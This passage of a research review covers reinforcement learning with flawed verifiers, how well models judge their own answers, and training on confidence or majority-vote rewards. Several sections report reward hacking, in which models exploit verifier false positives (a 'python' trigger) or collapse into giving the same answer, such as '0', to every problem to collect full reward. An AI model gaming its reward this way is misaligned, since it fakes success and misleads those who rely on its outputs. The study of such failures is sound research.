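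In another experiment in the review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that every answer to those questions received the wrong reward. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were accurate. Such a low starting score suggests that much of the gain came from learning how to present an answer. The flipped questions had nothing else in common, so what the model learned from the other 60% carried over. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped (where J averaged over questions is 0.4), so models differ in how much of this error they can tolerate.

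Gupta and Joshi also report that training with model judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half of the outputs are good, an accuracy of 81% corresponds to a J of 0.62, which is more than enough for learning if the errors are random. The less accurate judges' errors probably followed a pattern that training could reinforce.

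Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the outcome depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the agent can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the agent can trigger lead to a plateau or a collapse. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Error rates that change during training

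J depends on both the verifier and the agent, because the share of bad outputs that a verifier accepts depends on which bad outputs the agent writes. In the arithmetic experiments, the verifier's rules stayed the same, but J fell towards zero when the models learned to exploit a false positive and rose when they learned to avoid a false negative.

It can also change without any exploitation. As an agent improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no access to reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Even if it had accepted every right answer, its J would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A verifier like this might work well for training a weak agent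 but become nearly useless as the agent improves.

That comparison used different models rather than following one model through training. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that the shift occurs with verifiers that have a reference answer or a test suite. In Zhang's experiments, false positives did not become more common as the models improved, which is some evidence against a universal decline.

### Correcting for known error rates

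If the error rates are known and stable, one can rescale the reward so that it is right on average. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this for agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the agent had completed its task. Let r be this verdict, 1 or 0. The corrected reward is

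$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

With the verifier that accepts 80% of good programs and 30% of bad ones, an accepted program now gets a reward of (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.6. Good programs average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 and bad ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the error rates on a separate set of tasks with human-checked outcomes, then trained agents with PPO. The figures below are for agents trained separately for each operating system.

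| Benchmark | No training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Raw verdicts helped on all three benchmarks, and corrected ones helped by another 5.1 points on average. The reason for such a large extra gain is not obvious, because the correction only subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another constant. A baseline cancels the subtraction, and the division mostly changes the size of the updates. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the whole correction. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a transformation leaves the expected direction of learning unchanged, and suggest that the scale may affect PPO in practice. They report one success rate per setting without error bars, so some of the difference could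 also be chance.

The correction assumes that J is positive, that the measured rates stay valid during training, and that errors depend only on whether the output is good. It would not help with "python", because every output with that word would still earn the higher reward. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction also failed when wrong labels were copied from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true noise rates.

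### Removing the errors

Egashira and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, alternating between the flawed verifier and a perfect one. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to recover most of the lost performance. Recovering from the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Once every output contained the trigger, the flawed verifier gave them all the same reward, so the models learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier.

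When errors are specific to certain tasks, a developer can look for them before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted which tasks would later leak reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of the false positives, though some of those repairs would have been to the extended tests.

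Multiple-choice questions allow false positives even with a perfect answer key, because an agent can choose the right option for a bad reason. If sound reasoning always leads to the right option and unsound reasoning leads to a random one, J for detecting sound reasoning is 0.5 with two options and 0.9 with ten. Lucky guesses add random errors to the reward, which should mainly slow learning. But an agent can also learn to eliminate obviously wrong options and reuse that strategy on other questions.

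Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, trained two models on questions with one right and one wrong option, then tested them on questions with ten options. When the wrong option was the one the model being trained was least likely to choose, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% and Qwen2-7B 39.9%. With a randomly chosen wrong option, they scored 52.4% and 46.7%, and with the one they were most likely to choose, 53.2% and 47.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding wrong options that the model was unlikely to choose. Training with wrong options that a much stronger model was likely to choose gave slightly worse results than training with random ones, which suggests that the wrong option has to match the mistakes of the model being trained.

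Training on questions with more options also helped, but partly because the test questions had ten. Llama reached 58.6% after training on the original ten-option questions. It reached 56.1% when it added eight wrong options of its own to the two-option questions, about the same as with options written by far larger models. Guo and colleagues then developed a procedure that repeatedly replaces weak options with harder ones, which raised average accuracy on four medical benchmarks by about 3.2 points for each model. When the model writes its own options, they describe this as self-improvement without external supervision. Writing the options does make the model's training more informative, but the answer key still comes from outside.

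## Measurements of how well models judge their own outputs

An agent with an unreliable verifier might do better to rely on its own judgement. In theory, this works only if the agent tends to rate its better outputs higher, which is also the condition for a positive generation-verification gap. Researchers test this by asking a model questions with known answers, without training it further, and comparing its confidence in each answer with whether the answer is correct.

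### Calibration and discrimination

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 0.7 confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Discrimination* is the ability to score right answers higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 is what random scores would give on average.

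A model can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence does not distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

An example adapted from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows a less obvious failure. Suppose the program-writing agent makes ten attempts at each of two tasks. Nine of its programs for the easy task work, and it gives all ten a confidence of 0.9. One of its programs for the hard task works, and it gives all ten 0.1. The agent is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over the twenty programs is 0.9. But its scores don't distinguish good programs from bad ones for the same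 task, so its AUROC within each task is 0.5. If these scores were the reward, the agent would learn nothing from them under GRPO, which compares outputs for the same prompt.

For self-improvement, then, the figure that matters most is the within-question AUROC. It is the same quantity as the chance of a correct pick in the two-draft example of the theory section. Most studies instead pool answers to different questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into two parts:

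$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A study with one answer per question has a λ of zero, so its result says nothing about whether the model can choose between its own attempts.

### Token probabilities

Zhou and colleagues measured discrimination both pooled across questions and within single questions. They tested five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. One of their two best measures was the gap in log-probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. Its pooled AUROC was 0.80, but its average AUROC within single questions was only 0.615. About 99% of the right–wrong pairs in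 the pooled calculation came from different questions, so within-question performance hardly affected the pooled AUROC.

With a within-question AUROC of 0.615, the example agent could raise its share of good programs from 40% to 45.5% by writing two drafts and keeping the one it scored higher. Using the pooled AUROC instead would give an incorrect estimate of 54%.

Results ranged from 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.674 for Qwen3-8B. The average log-probability of the likeliest token, which is close to the score in the sharpening theorems, reached only 0.528 across models. Scoring only the final answer's tokens reached 0.633, slightly better than scoring the whole response with the log-probability gap. Zhou and colleagues weighted the votes of 256 responses by certainty over the last 500 tokens, which raised accuracy from 78.7% under a simple majority vote to 79.7%.

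### Stated confidence and agreement between samples

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models to estimate the probability that their own answers were true, and reported that large models could do this fairly well. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on three open reasoning models, using 17 sets of questions. Each model answered every question ten times and stated its confidence as a number. The researchers also measured agreement, the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The table shows AUROC averaged over the models and tasks in each field.

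| Signal | Mathematics | Other science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement among eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both signals combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining both signals over two samples worked better than using either one over eight, so the signals must carry partly different information. However, Del and colleagues scored only one answer per question at a time, so their figures measure only how well a model can tell which questions it is likely to get right. Agreement also cannot distinguish between two samples that give the same answer to a question.

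Stated confidence also varies little. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers also clustered at high values. Smaller models without long reasoning behave similarly. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, which depended on the 3–13% of responses in which the model stated less than its maximum confidence.

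Stated confidence can have a low calibration error and still be poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), calibration error was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement and 0.037 for a signal from the model's activations, with no reliable difference between them. But agreement had more than twice the *resolution* of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy differed much more between answers with high and low agreement than between answers with high and low stated confidence.

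### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Training the probe does not change the model. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) uses probes to argue that activations can contain signals of correctness that the model's output does not reflect.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, applied the method to six reasoning models. They cut each solution into pieces that ended in an intermediate answer, had another model mark those answers right or wrong, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of each piece. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 and 0.84 on two mathematics sets and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe on the ordinary Llama model of that size did much worse, which suggests that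 training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. The probes transferred well between some mathematics sets, but one trained on school mathematics scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

The standard objection is that the probe may learn the task from its labels. Mao and colleagues quote Hewitt and Liang's 2019 question, "has the probe just learned the task?" One reply is to keep the probe too simple to do the task itself. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on one small model with a linear probe trained on only 20 problems. Another reply is to train a second classifier on the text alone. After the first step of a solution, their probe scored 0.79 and the text classifier 0.59. However, this comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the text classifier only counted words and could not follow the mathematics.

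Mao and colleagues propose random-reward training as an alternative because it gives the model no labels to learn from. The method measures what a model could do after further training rather than what its activations contain now.

A probe can pass all these tests and still detect only how hard the question is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes could predict success before the model had written anything, so there was not yet an attempt to judge. Bulut tested whether a probe was detecting only difficulty, using public data from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. A probe on the activations after only four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance.

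Bulut also built a predictor that read neither the problem nor the solution. It scored each attempt by the success rate of other attempts at the same problem and reached 0.873 on 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. A high score pooled across problems is therefore weak evidence of self-judgement unless the study compares attempts at the same problem or shows that the probe beats a predictor based on the question alone.

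Some signal remains after these controls. Bulut trained a separate probe for each of 22 problems, and three of the probes reached between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. For two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the probe may have picked up that the model was about to answer without much reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that ranked the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features. On a second set, it succeeded in 76% of the pairs in which the wrong answer came earlier in the text and 52% of the rest, so this probe may also mainly detect an early finish.

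Bulut's within-problem test covers only the first 512 tokens of a solution, whereas Zhang and colleagues read the activations where an answer appears, which may well contain more information about whether it is correct. Bulut predicts that the same controls would substantially reduce Zhang and colleagues' figures, but nobody seems to have tested this. Yuan and colleagues compared whole solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions got higher error scores in the ordinary models, but the one reasoning model showed no reliable difference, and only 14 problems were usable for it.

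### Unaided self-correction

Judging an answer helps with revision only if the model can then fix the answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to fix their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse.

Reasoning models now check their work unprompted. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight such models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and marked each place where a candidate answer appeared. More than 90% of the passages after the first candidate answer confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones, and the text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens.

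These figures understate self-correction. Kang and colleagues started counting at the first candidate answer, so a mistake the model caught earlier was credited to that answer and not counted as a correction. The share of corrections must also be small when most first answers are already right. Still, the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were good at recognizing their own errors.

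Detecting wrong answers may not be the main obstacle to self-correction. When Yuan and colleagues had two ordinary models retry every problem, accuracy fell by 3 points. When they used an answer key to choose which answers the models retried, accuracy rose by only 1 point.

### Self-preference, length and other distortions

*Self-preference* means scoring one's own outputs above equally good outputs from someone else. If an agent compares only its own outputs, an equal bonus for all of them cancels out of the advantage, just as a constant reward does. The bias would still do harm if the bonus were larger for outputs more typical of the agent, because training would favour its habits regardless of quality. Each model in the measurements above judged only its own answers, so the results cannot show how large this bias is.

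There is better evidence that models come to favor the answer they keep. *Not One Belief* (2026) compares several signals on the same conversations. Before a user tried to persuade the model, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.564, while the likelihood of the answer, a probe and the model's estimate that the answer was true were all close to 0.85. Afterward, likelihood fell to 0.630 and stated confidence rose to 0.729. The paper attributes this to the scores starting to follow whichever answer the model kept. The correct answer stayed the same, so the change came from the conversation.

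*Length bias* means the score depends on an output's length as well as its quality. Summed log-probability has this bias by construction. If two programs are equally good and have the same average log-probability per token, the one with twice as many tokens gets a score twice as far below zero. Averaging over tokens removes that effect but leaves others. Zhou and colleagues found higher certainty for punctuation, symbols and digits than for ordinary words in every model they tested, so an answer can gain certainty by containing more formulas.

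Stated confidence can also depend on length. *Verbal Confidence Saturation* found that in one model, longer reasoning went with lower confidence (rank correlation −0.41). The correlation was still −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty. This control is weaker than holding quality fixed, because a longer solution may be more likely to be wrong than a shorter one to the same question.

### Where checking is easier and where it is not

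The filtering experiments by Song and colleagues, described in the theory section, produced large gains for one model on small Sudoku puzzles and almost none on trivia. Confidence measurements show a similar contrast. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), models stated their confidence before and after solving each problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.500 before solving to 0.791 after. The gains for factual recall were modest, probably because working through a calculation produces evidence about the answer, while trying to remember a fact mostly does not.

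However, the broad subject area is a poor guide to how well models judge their own outputs. In Del and colleagues' single-sample results, school mathematics scored 0.687, below engineering and business (both 0.792) but above history (0.636) and law (0.574).

How well a model judges its own answers also depends on the difficulty of the questions within a field. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.781 on two medical tests where a model answered most questions correctly. On a much harder test, where it answered 14.8% correctly, its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 41.0% of the hard questions right but had an AUROC of 0.408, so its confidence tended to be slightly higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

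In programming, an agent can run tests instead of relying on its confidence. In the Codex experiment from the first section, tests were by far the better way to choose among attempts. A model's taste in writing is difficult even to measure, because there is no answer key from which to calculate an AUROC, and two good essays on the same subject may have nothing in common that a program could count. Researchers would have to use people's ratings, which would measure how well the model predicts what those people like.

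### Whether the model uses the signal

These methods can read a standard from a model, but none of them shows that the standard guides what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues found signs that it often does not. Left alone, the model kept reasoning after their probe gave an answer a high probability of being correct. Stopping it at that point saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy.

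*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) distinguishes noticing an error from acting on it. The researchers inserted errors into a model's reasoning and trained a probe to detect them. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probe detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.985, but its AUROC for predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong was 0.49, about chance.

Yuan and colleagues tried using their probe to improve the models' answers. Shifting the activations away from the direction associated with error raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and blending in activations from a correct solution could reduce accuracy to zero. They also used the probe to choose among 12 attempts at each problem. With the smaller of two models, at least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. The probe picked a right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With the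 larger model, the probe did no better than chance.

They conclude that the signal reflects the model's reasoning but does not affect it. The selection result has a simpler explanation. Choosing among finished answers does not require the signal to affect the reasoning, so a probe that fails at this task is probably poor at ranking attempts at the same problem, whatever its pooled AUROC.

Even a successful intervention would need a control. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) pushed models' activations in various directions and counted how often a wrong answer turned into a refusal. Uncertain errors turned into refusals more easily than confident ones. A push in a random direction produced the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not show that a push acted on the model's own sense of doubt.

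## Experiments that reward confidence or agreement

A model's answers are somewhat more likely to be right when it is confident or when its samples agree. In 2025 several research groups began to use these signals as the reward, without an answer key. Accuracy usually rose at first, sometimes as fast as with rewards based on correct answers. In most of the longer runs it then fell, often while the training reward was still rising.

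### Two kinds of reward without an answer key

Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens as it writes. For an output y of |y| tokens, let π_t be the model's probability distribution over the token at position t. The most direct reward is the probability of the whole output:

$$r_{\text{prob}} = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_t(y_t)$$

Taking the logarithm and dividing by the length gives the average log-probability per token, which researchers in this area call "trajectory-level entropy":

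$$r_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_t(y_t)$$

*Entropy minimization* takes into account every token the model might have chosen, and rewards low entropy H at each position:

$$r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H(\pi_t)$$

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a fourth measure, *self-certainty*, in a method they named Intuitor. It measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

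$$r_{\text{sc}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

Entropy and self-certainty can rank the confidence of two predictions differently. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. One prediction gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The second has lower entropy (0.59 against 0.79), so entropy minimization rewards it more. But the first has higher self-certainty (1.27 against 0.90), because self-certainty depends heavily on how little probability the unlikely tokens get, even when two likely tokens are tied.

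In Intuitor, the model writes several solutions to a problem and computes the self-certainty of each. GRPO uses these scores in place of a verifier's rewards. The self-certainty at a position does not depend on which token the model picks there. A token can therefore raise a solution's score only by leading to later positions where the model is more confident, for example by starting a method that the model knows well.

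Agreement rewards compare final answers instead of probabilities. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, has the model answer a question N times and treats the most common answer as correct:

$$r(y_i) = \mathbf{1}\Big[\operatorname{ans}(y_i) = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\operatorname{ans}(y_j)=a]\Big]$$

The symbol **1** is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If five of eight solutions agree, GRPO gives each of the five an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three −1.29.

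Many of these rewards can be correct even when the majority is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time, and spreads the other 70% over many different mistakes. The scattered mistakes get a reward of 0, so 70% of the rewards are correct. This accuracy does not help on this problem, because the reward accepts none of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones, which makes Youden's index −0.22.

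### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems. They compared rewarding self-certainty with rewarding correct answers and, for the larger model, with rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. They tested the models on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500), writing programs (LiveCodeBench), and predicting a program's output (CRUXEval).

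| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5B, correct answers | 74.7% | 56.0% | 5.6% | 32.8% |
| 1.5B, self-certainty | 71.1% | 53.0% | 9.9% | 29.6% |
| 3B, untrained | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| 3B, correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| 3B, majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
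| 3B, self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The smaller model's enormous gains are weak evidence of better reasoning, because it started out producing repetitive text in the chat format that the researchers used for most of the tests. The larger model's results are more informative. Rewarding self-certainty improved its mathematics scores about three quarters as much as rewarding correct answers did, and improved its programming scores more, although it had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole solution and not just the final answer. When they used self-certainty to train the same model on programming problems instead, it scored almost the same on the two programming tests as it had after training on mathematics. The reward may therefore have mainly improved something general, such as how the model lays out its answers.

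*TTRL* trains a model directly on unlabelled test problems and reports that the trained model can do better than the original model's majority vote. This is consistent with the convergence theorem in the theory section, because the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so training on some can change the majority answer on others.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. At its peak, the model roughly doubled its average accuracy on three other competition sets. With two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy matched that from training on correct answers, within statistical uncertainty. But Shao and colleagues found that coin-toss rewards also raised this model's scores, by 10.2 points on one of those competition sets. Comparing the trained model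 with the untrained one therefore overstates how much the votes contributed.

### Longer training

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-certainty and both entropy rewards on Qwen base models, using the same 7,500 problems as Zhao and colleagues. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, eventually falling below its starting level. Only Qwen2.5-Math kept improving.

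They also counted how many MATH-500 answers from Qwen2.5-3B were correct, and how many of those were in the required format.

| Training steps | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The early gain therefore came entirely from formatting. By step 40, the model had lost 30 answers that it could originally get right. (The paper's text reports a fall to 235 correct answers, but according to its breakdown, 235 is the number of wrong answers.) Zhao and colleagues finished well above the starting score with the same model, data and number of problems per update, so the timing of the decline must depend on other settings.

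Zhang and colleagues attribute the score's rise and fall to the model going from too little confidence to too much. As entropy falls, the model uses fewer words like "but", "wait" and "because", which often appear where it reconsiders or extends its reasoning. At first this helps it reach an answer before it hits the length limit, but later it settles too early on its first idea. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, the frequency of these words fell most in the first 20 steps (from 0.007 to 0.004), while the score was rising, so their loss cannot by itself explain the later decline.

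They also prove that all three rewards reduce entropy, but the proof for self-certainty does not quite describe GRPO. It assumes that training adjusts the parameters to raise the self-certainty score itself, whereas GRPO treats each score as a fixed number and changes the probability of the output that received it. When outputs are one token long, all outputs to a prompt have the same self-certainty, so GRPO would make no update. The experiments, in which entropy did fall, are better evidence.

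The decline can be more abrupt when the reward comes from majority votes. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, about halfway through the first pass over the data. Soon afterwards, the average reward and the distance from the original model both jumped, and accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under the reward, because outputs that always agree always earn 1.

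A model can even do this while it is still solving the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a Qwen2.5-3B model trained for 846 steps on science questions and rewarded by majority vote. The model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. But it gave "0" as its final answer to both questions and received the full reward each time.

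### Five rewards compared

He and colleagues compared majority voting with the four confidence rewards on the same model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and tuned the settings for each reward separately. They trained it on the DAPO problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as or better than training on correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

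The rewards failed in three different ways. With self-certainty and majority voting, accuracy declined gradually and did not collapse during the first pass over the data. Self-certainty pushes the model less directly to raise a particular token's probability, and majority voting depends only on final answers.

Rewarding the probability of the whole output made answers shorter and shorter, because of the length bias described in the previous section. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer receives about 13,000 times the reward of a 100-token answer, whether or not it is right.

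The two entropy rewards led to repetition. They average over the length of the output, which removes the penalty for long answers but lets padding raise the reward. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.5. Adding 100 tokens of predictable repetition, at −0.01 each, raises the average to about −0.26 without changing the answer.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of outputs per problem, the batch size, and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly all the settings ended in a decline, though some lasted much longer than others. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data. They conclude that the decline may be a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem.

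They argue that training sharpens the model's initial preferences, which eventually does harm where those preferences are wrong. This explains why improvement stops, but not the whole collapse. As the theory section explained, sharpening alone would leave accuracy at the share of problems on which the original majority was right. In several of their runs, the share of rewards that matched the correct ones fell below 1%. Unless the original majority was almost never right, the model must have abandoned correct majority answers during training, as the model that answered "0" to everything did.

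### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues tested whether rewarding confidence corrects a model's mistakes by training a separate copy on each of 25 MATH problems, with the average log-probability as the reward. Each copy trained for 100 rounds with eight attempts per round. They tracked the model's *greedy* answer, the one it gives if it always picks the most likely next token.

In 22 of the 25 cases, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. The answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. For the two problems the model learned to solve, its most confident attempt in each round was usually correct even while its greedy answer was wrong. For the problem it stopped solving, the most confident attempt alternated between right and wrong. Training thus mostly followed the most confident attempt, so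 it could correct an error only if that attempt was already usually right.

More surprisingly, practising wrong answers can improve performance elsewhere. In the example from the theory section, the model began to solve two problems after training on other problems where its most confident attempts were mostly wrong. He and colleagues then tested this on a larger scale. They sampled 64 answers to each DAPO problem and selected 32 problems where a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. At most one or two of the 32 majority votes were right at any early training step, and after 100 steps none were, but the model still improved on two competition sets.

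One reason could be that the model learns a general habit of following its most confident line of reasoning. This helps on problems where that line is right, which may be most of the test problems, and hurts on the rest. The habit has to involve more than lower randomness at each token, because that would leave the most likely token unchanged and so could not have changed the greedy answers to the two earlier problems. Lower randomness could still raise the average accuracy of sampled answers, as in the experiment with 32 problems.

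Another possible reason is presentation, since even a wrong vote rewards finishing with a legible answer, as in Shao et al.'s wrong-answer experiment. He et al. favour the confidence explanation, but a run with coin-toss rewards on the same 32 problems would have helped to separate the two.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for the explanation in whole batches rather than single problems, and examines whether the errors in majority-vote rewards share a common component. If wrong votes on different problems push the parameters in unrelated directions, their effects partly cancel, while the useful part of the updates adds up. A template answer such as "0" changes the model in the same direction on every problem, so its effects accumulate instead.

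### Conditions that delay collapse

The number of training problems affected whether training collapsed. He and colleagues trained the model with majority votes on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and every run with 32 problems stayed stable while every run with 512 collapsed. The limit must lie between 128 and 512 problems for this model and length of training, but it could be different for others.

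They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps, a model trained on 512 problems was about twice as far from the original model as one trained on 32. But they measured this distance on the training problems, so it does not directly show how much the model changed elsewhere.

Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on a set of 30 problems, and they offer a more mechanical explanation. The model's attempts at each problem soon all agree, which makes the reward constant, so training stops by itself. With a large set, the model keeps meeting problems on which its attempts still disagree, so the pressure to agree continues. This would make majority voting relatively safe for adapting a model to a small set of test problems, which is how *TTRL* uses it. In experiments by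 He and colleagues, training on the 40 problems of one competition set improved accuracy on that set and on another one, without a collapse.

Earlier fine-tuning also helped. In a comparison by He and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed within 200 steps of training on majority votes. A model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did not collapse during the run. The base model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later.

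Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rewards did little for fine-tuned models. They mixed the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved with self-certainty training, and those at 0.44 or below hardly did. This is compatible with the results of He and colleagues, who studied which models last longest in training rather than which improve. A base model that often misses the required format has more to gain in the first few steps. A fine-tuned model has already made most of that gain, but its majority answers are more reliable, so it can train longer before they go wrong.

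He and colleagues used the timing of collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with correct answers. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the correct ones. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more, as measured on the 30 problems of one competition. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and measuring it took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training needed.

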